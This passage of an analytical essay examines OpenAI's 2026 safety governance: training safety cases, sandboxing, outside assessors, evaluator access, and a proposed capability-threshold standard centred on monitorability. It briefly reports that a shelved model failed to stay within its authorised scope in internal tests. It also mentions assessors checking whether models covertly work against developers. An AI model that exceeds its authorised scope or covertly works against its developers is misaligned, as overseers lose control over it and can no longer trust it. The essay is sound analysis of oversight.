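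OpenAI takes the opposite default for AI systems that improve themselves with full autonomy. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company's position that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". That rules out a step when nobody can tell whether it is safe, while Amodei's wording allows a company to take it.

For ordinary training, OpenAI's standard is less clear. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a highly capable model. By August 2026 the company was rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce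 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the training run. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to train the model. The size of that burden depends on what would satisfy the managers, who all work for the company. Because the standard is "aspirational", they are free to accept less than a full safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also don't cover release.

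OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was easier to justify. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). That behaviour was reason enough to shelve it, without any premise about the model's values. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, but it is harder to decide what to do with a model that passes them all while its goals remain unknown.

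OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that during training the company relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access. So OpenAI can largely do without the premise about values while a model is locked in, but needs it more once the model has access to people's computers. A safety review before each stage is a sensible place to ask for the extra evidence.

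In November, OpenAI also named four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
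- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Depending on the task, they may see training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. This access should provide the independent verification that Navaie found missing, but ITPro doesn't mention any power for them to stop a run or a release. Letting outsiders check a company's evidence tests it better, but the company can still decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

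Evaluators can also get less access than they were promised. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. The new assessors may get much longer, since OpenAI says its programme covers longer periods. Evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

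On the day Amodei announced his delay, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide standard in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The standard would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would make monitorability the main criterion for passing the first. One advantage of monitorability is that researchers can test it without first determining a model's goals.

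Perplexity is harder to defend as the measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. If developers did so themselves, each would use its own measurements to judge whether it had reached the point where proof is required.
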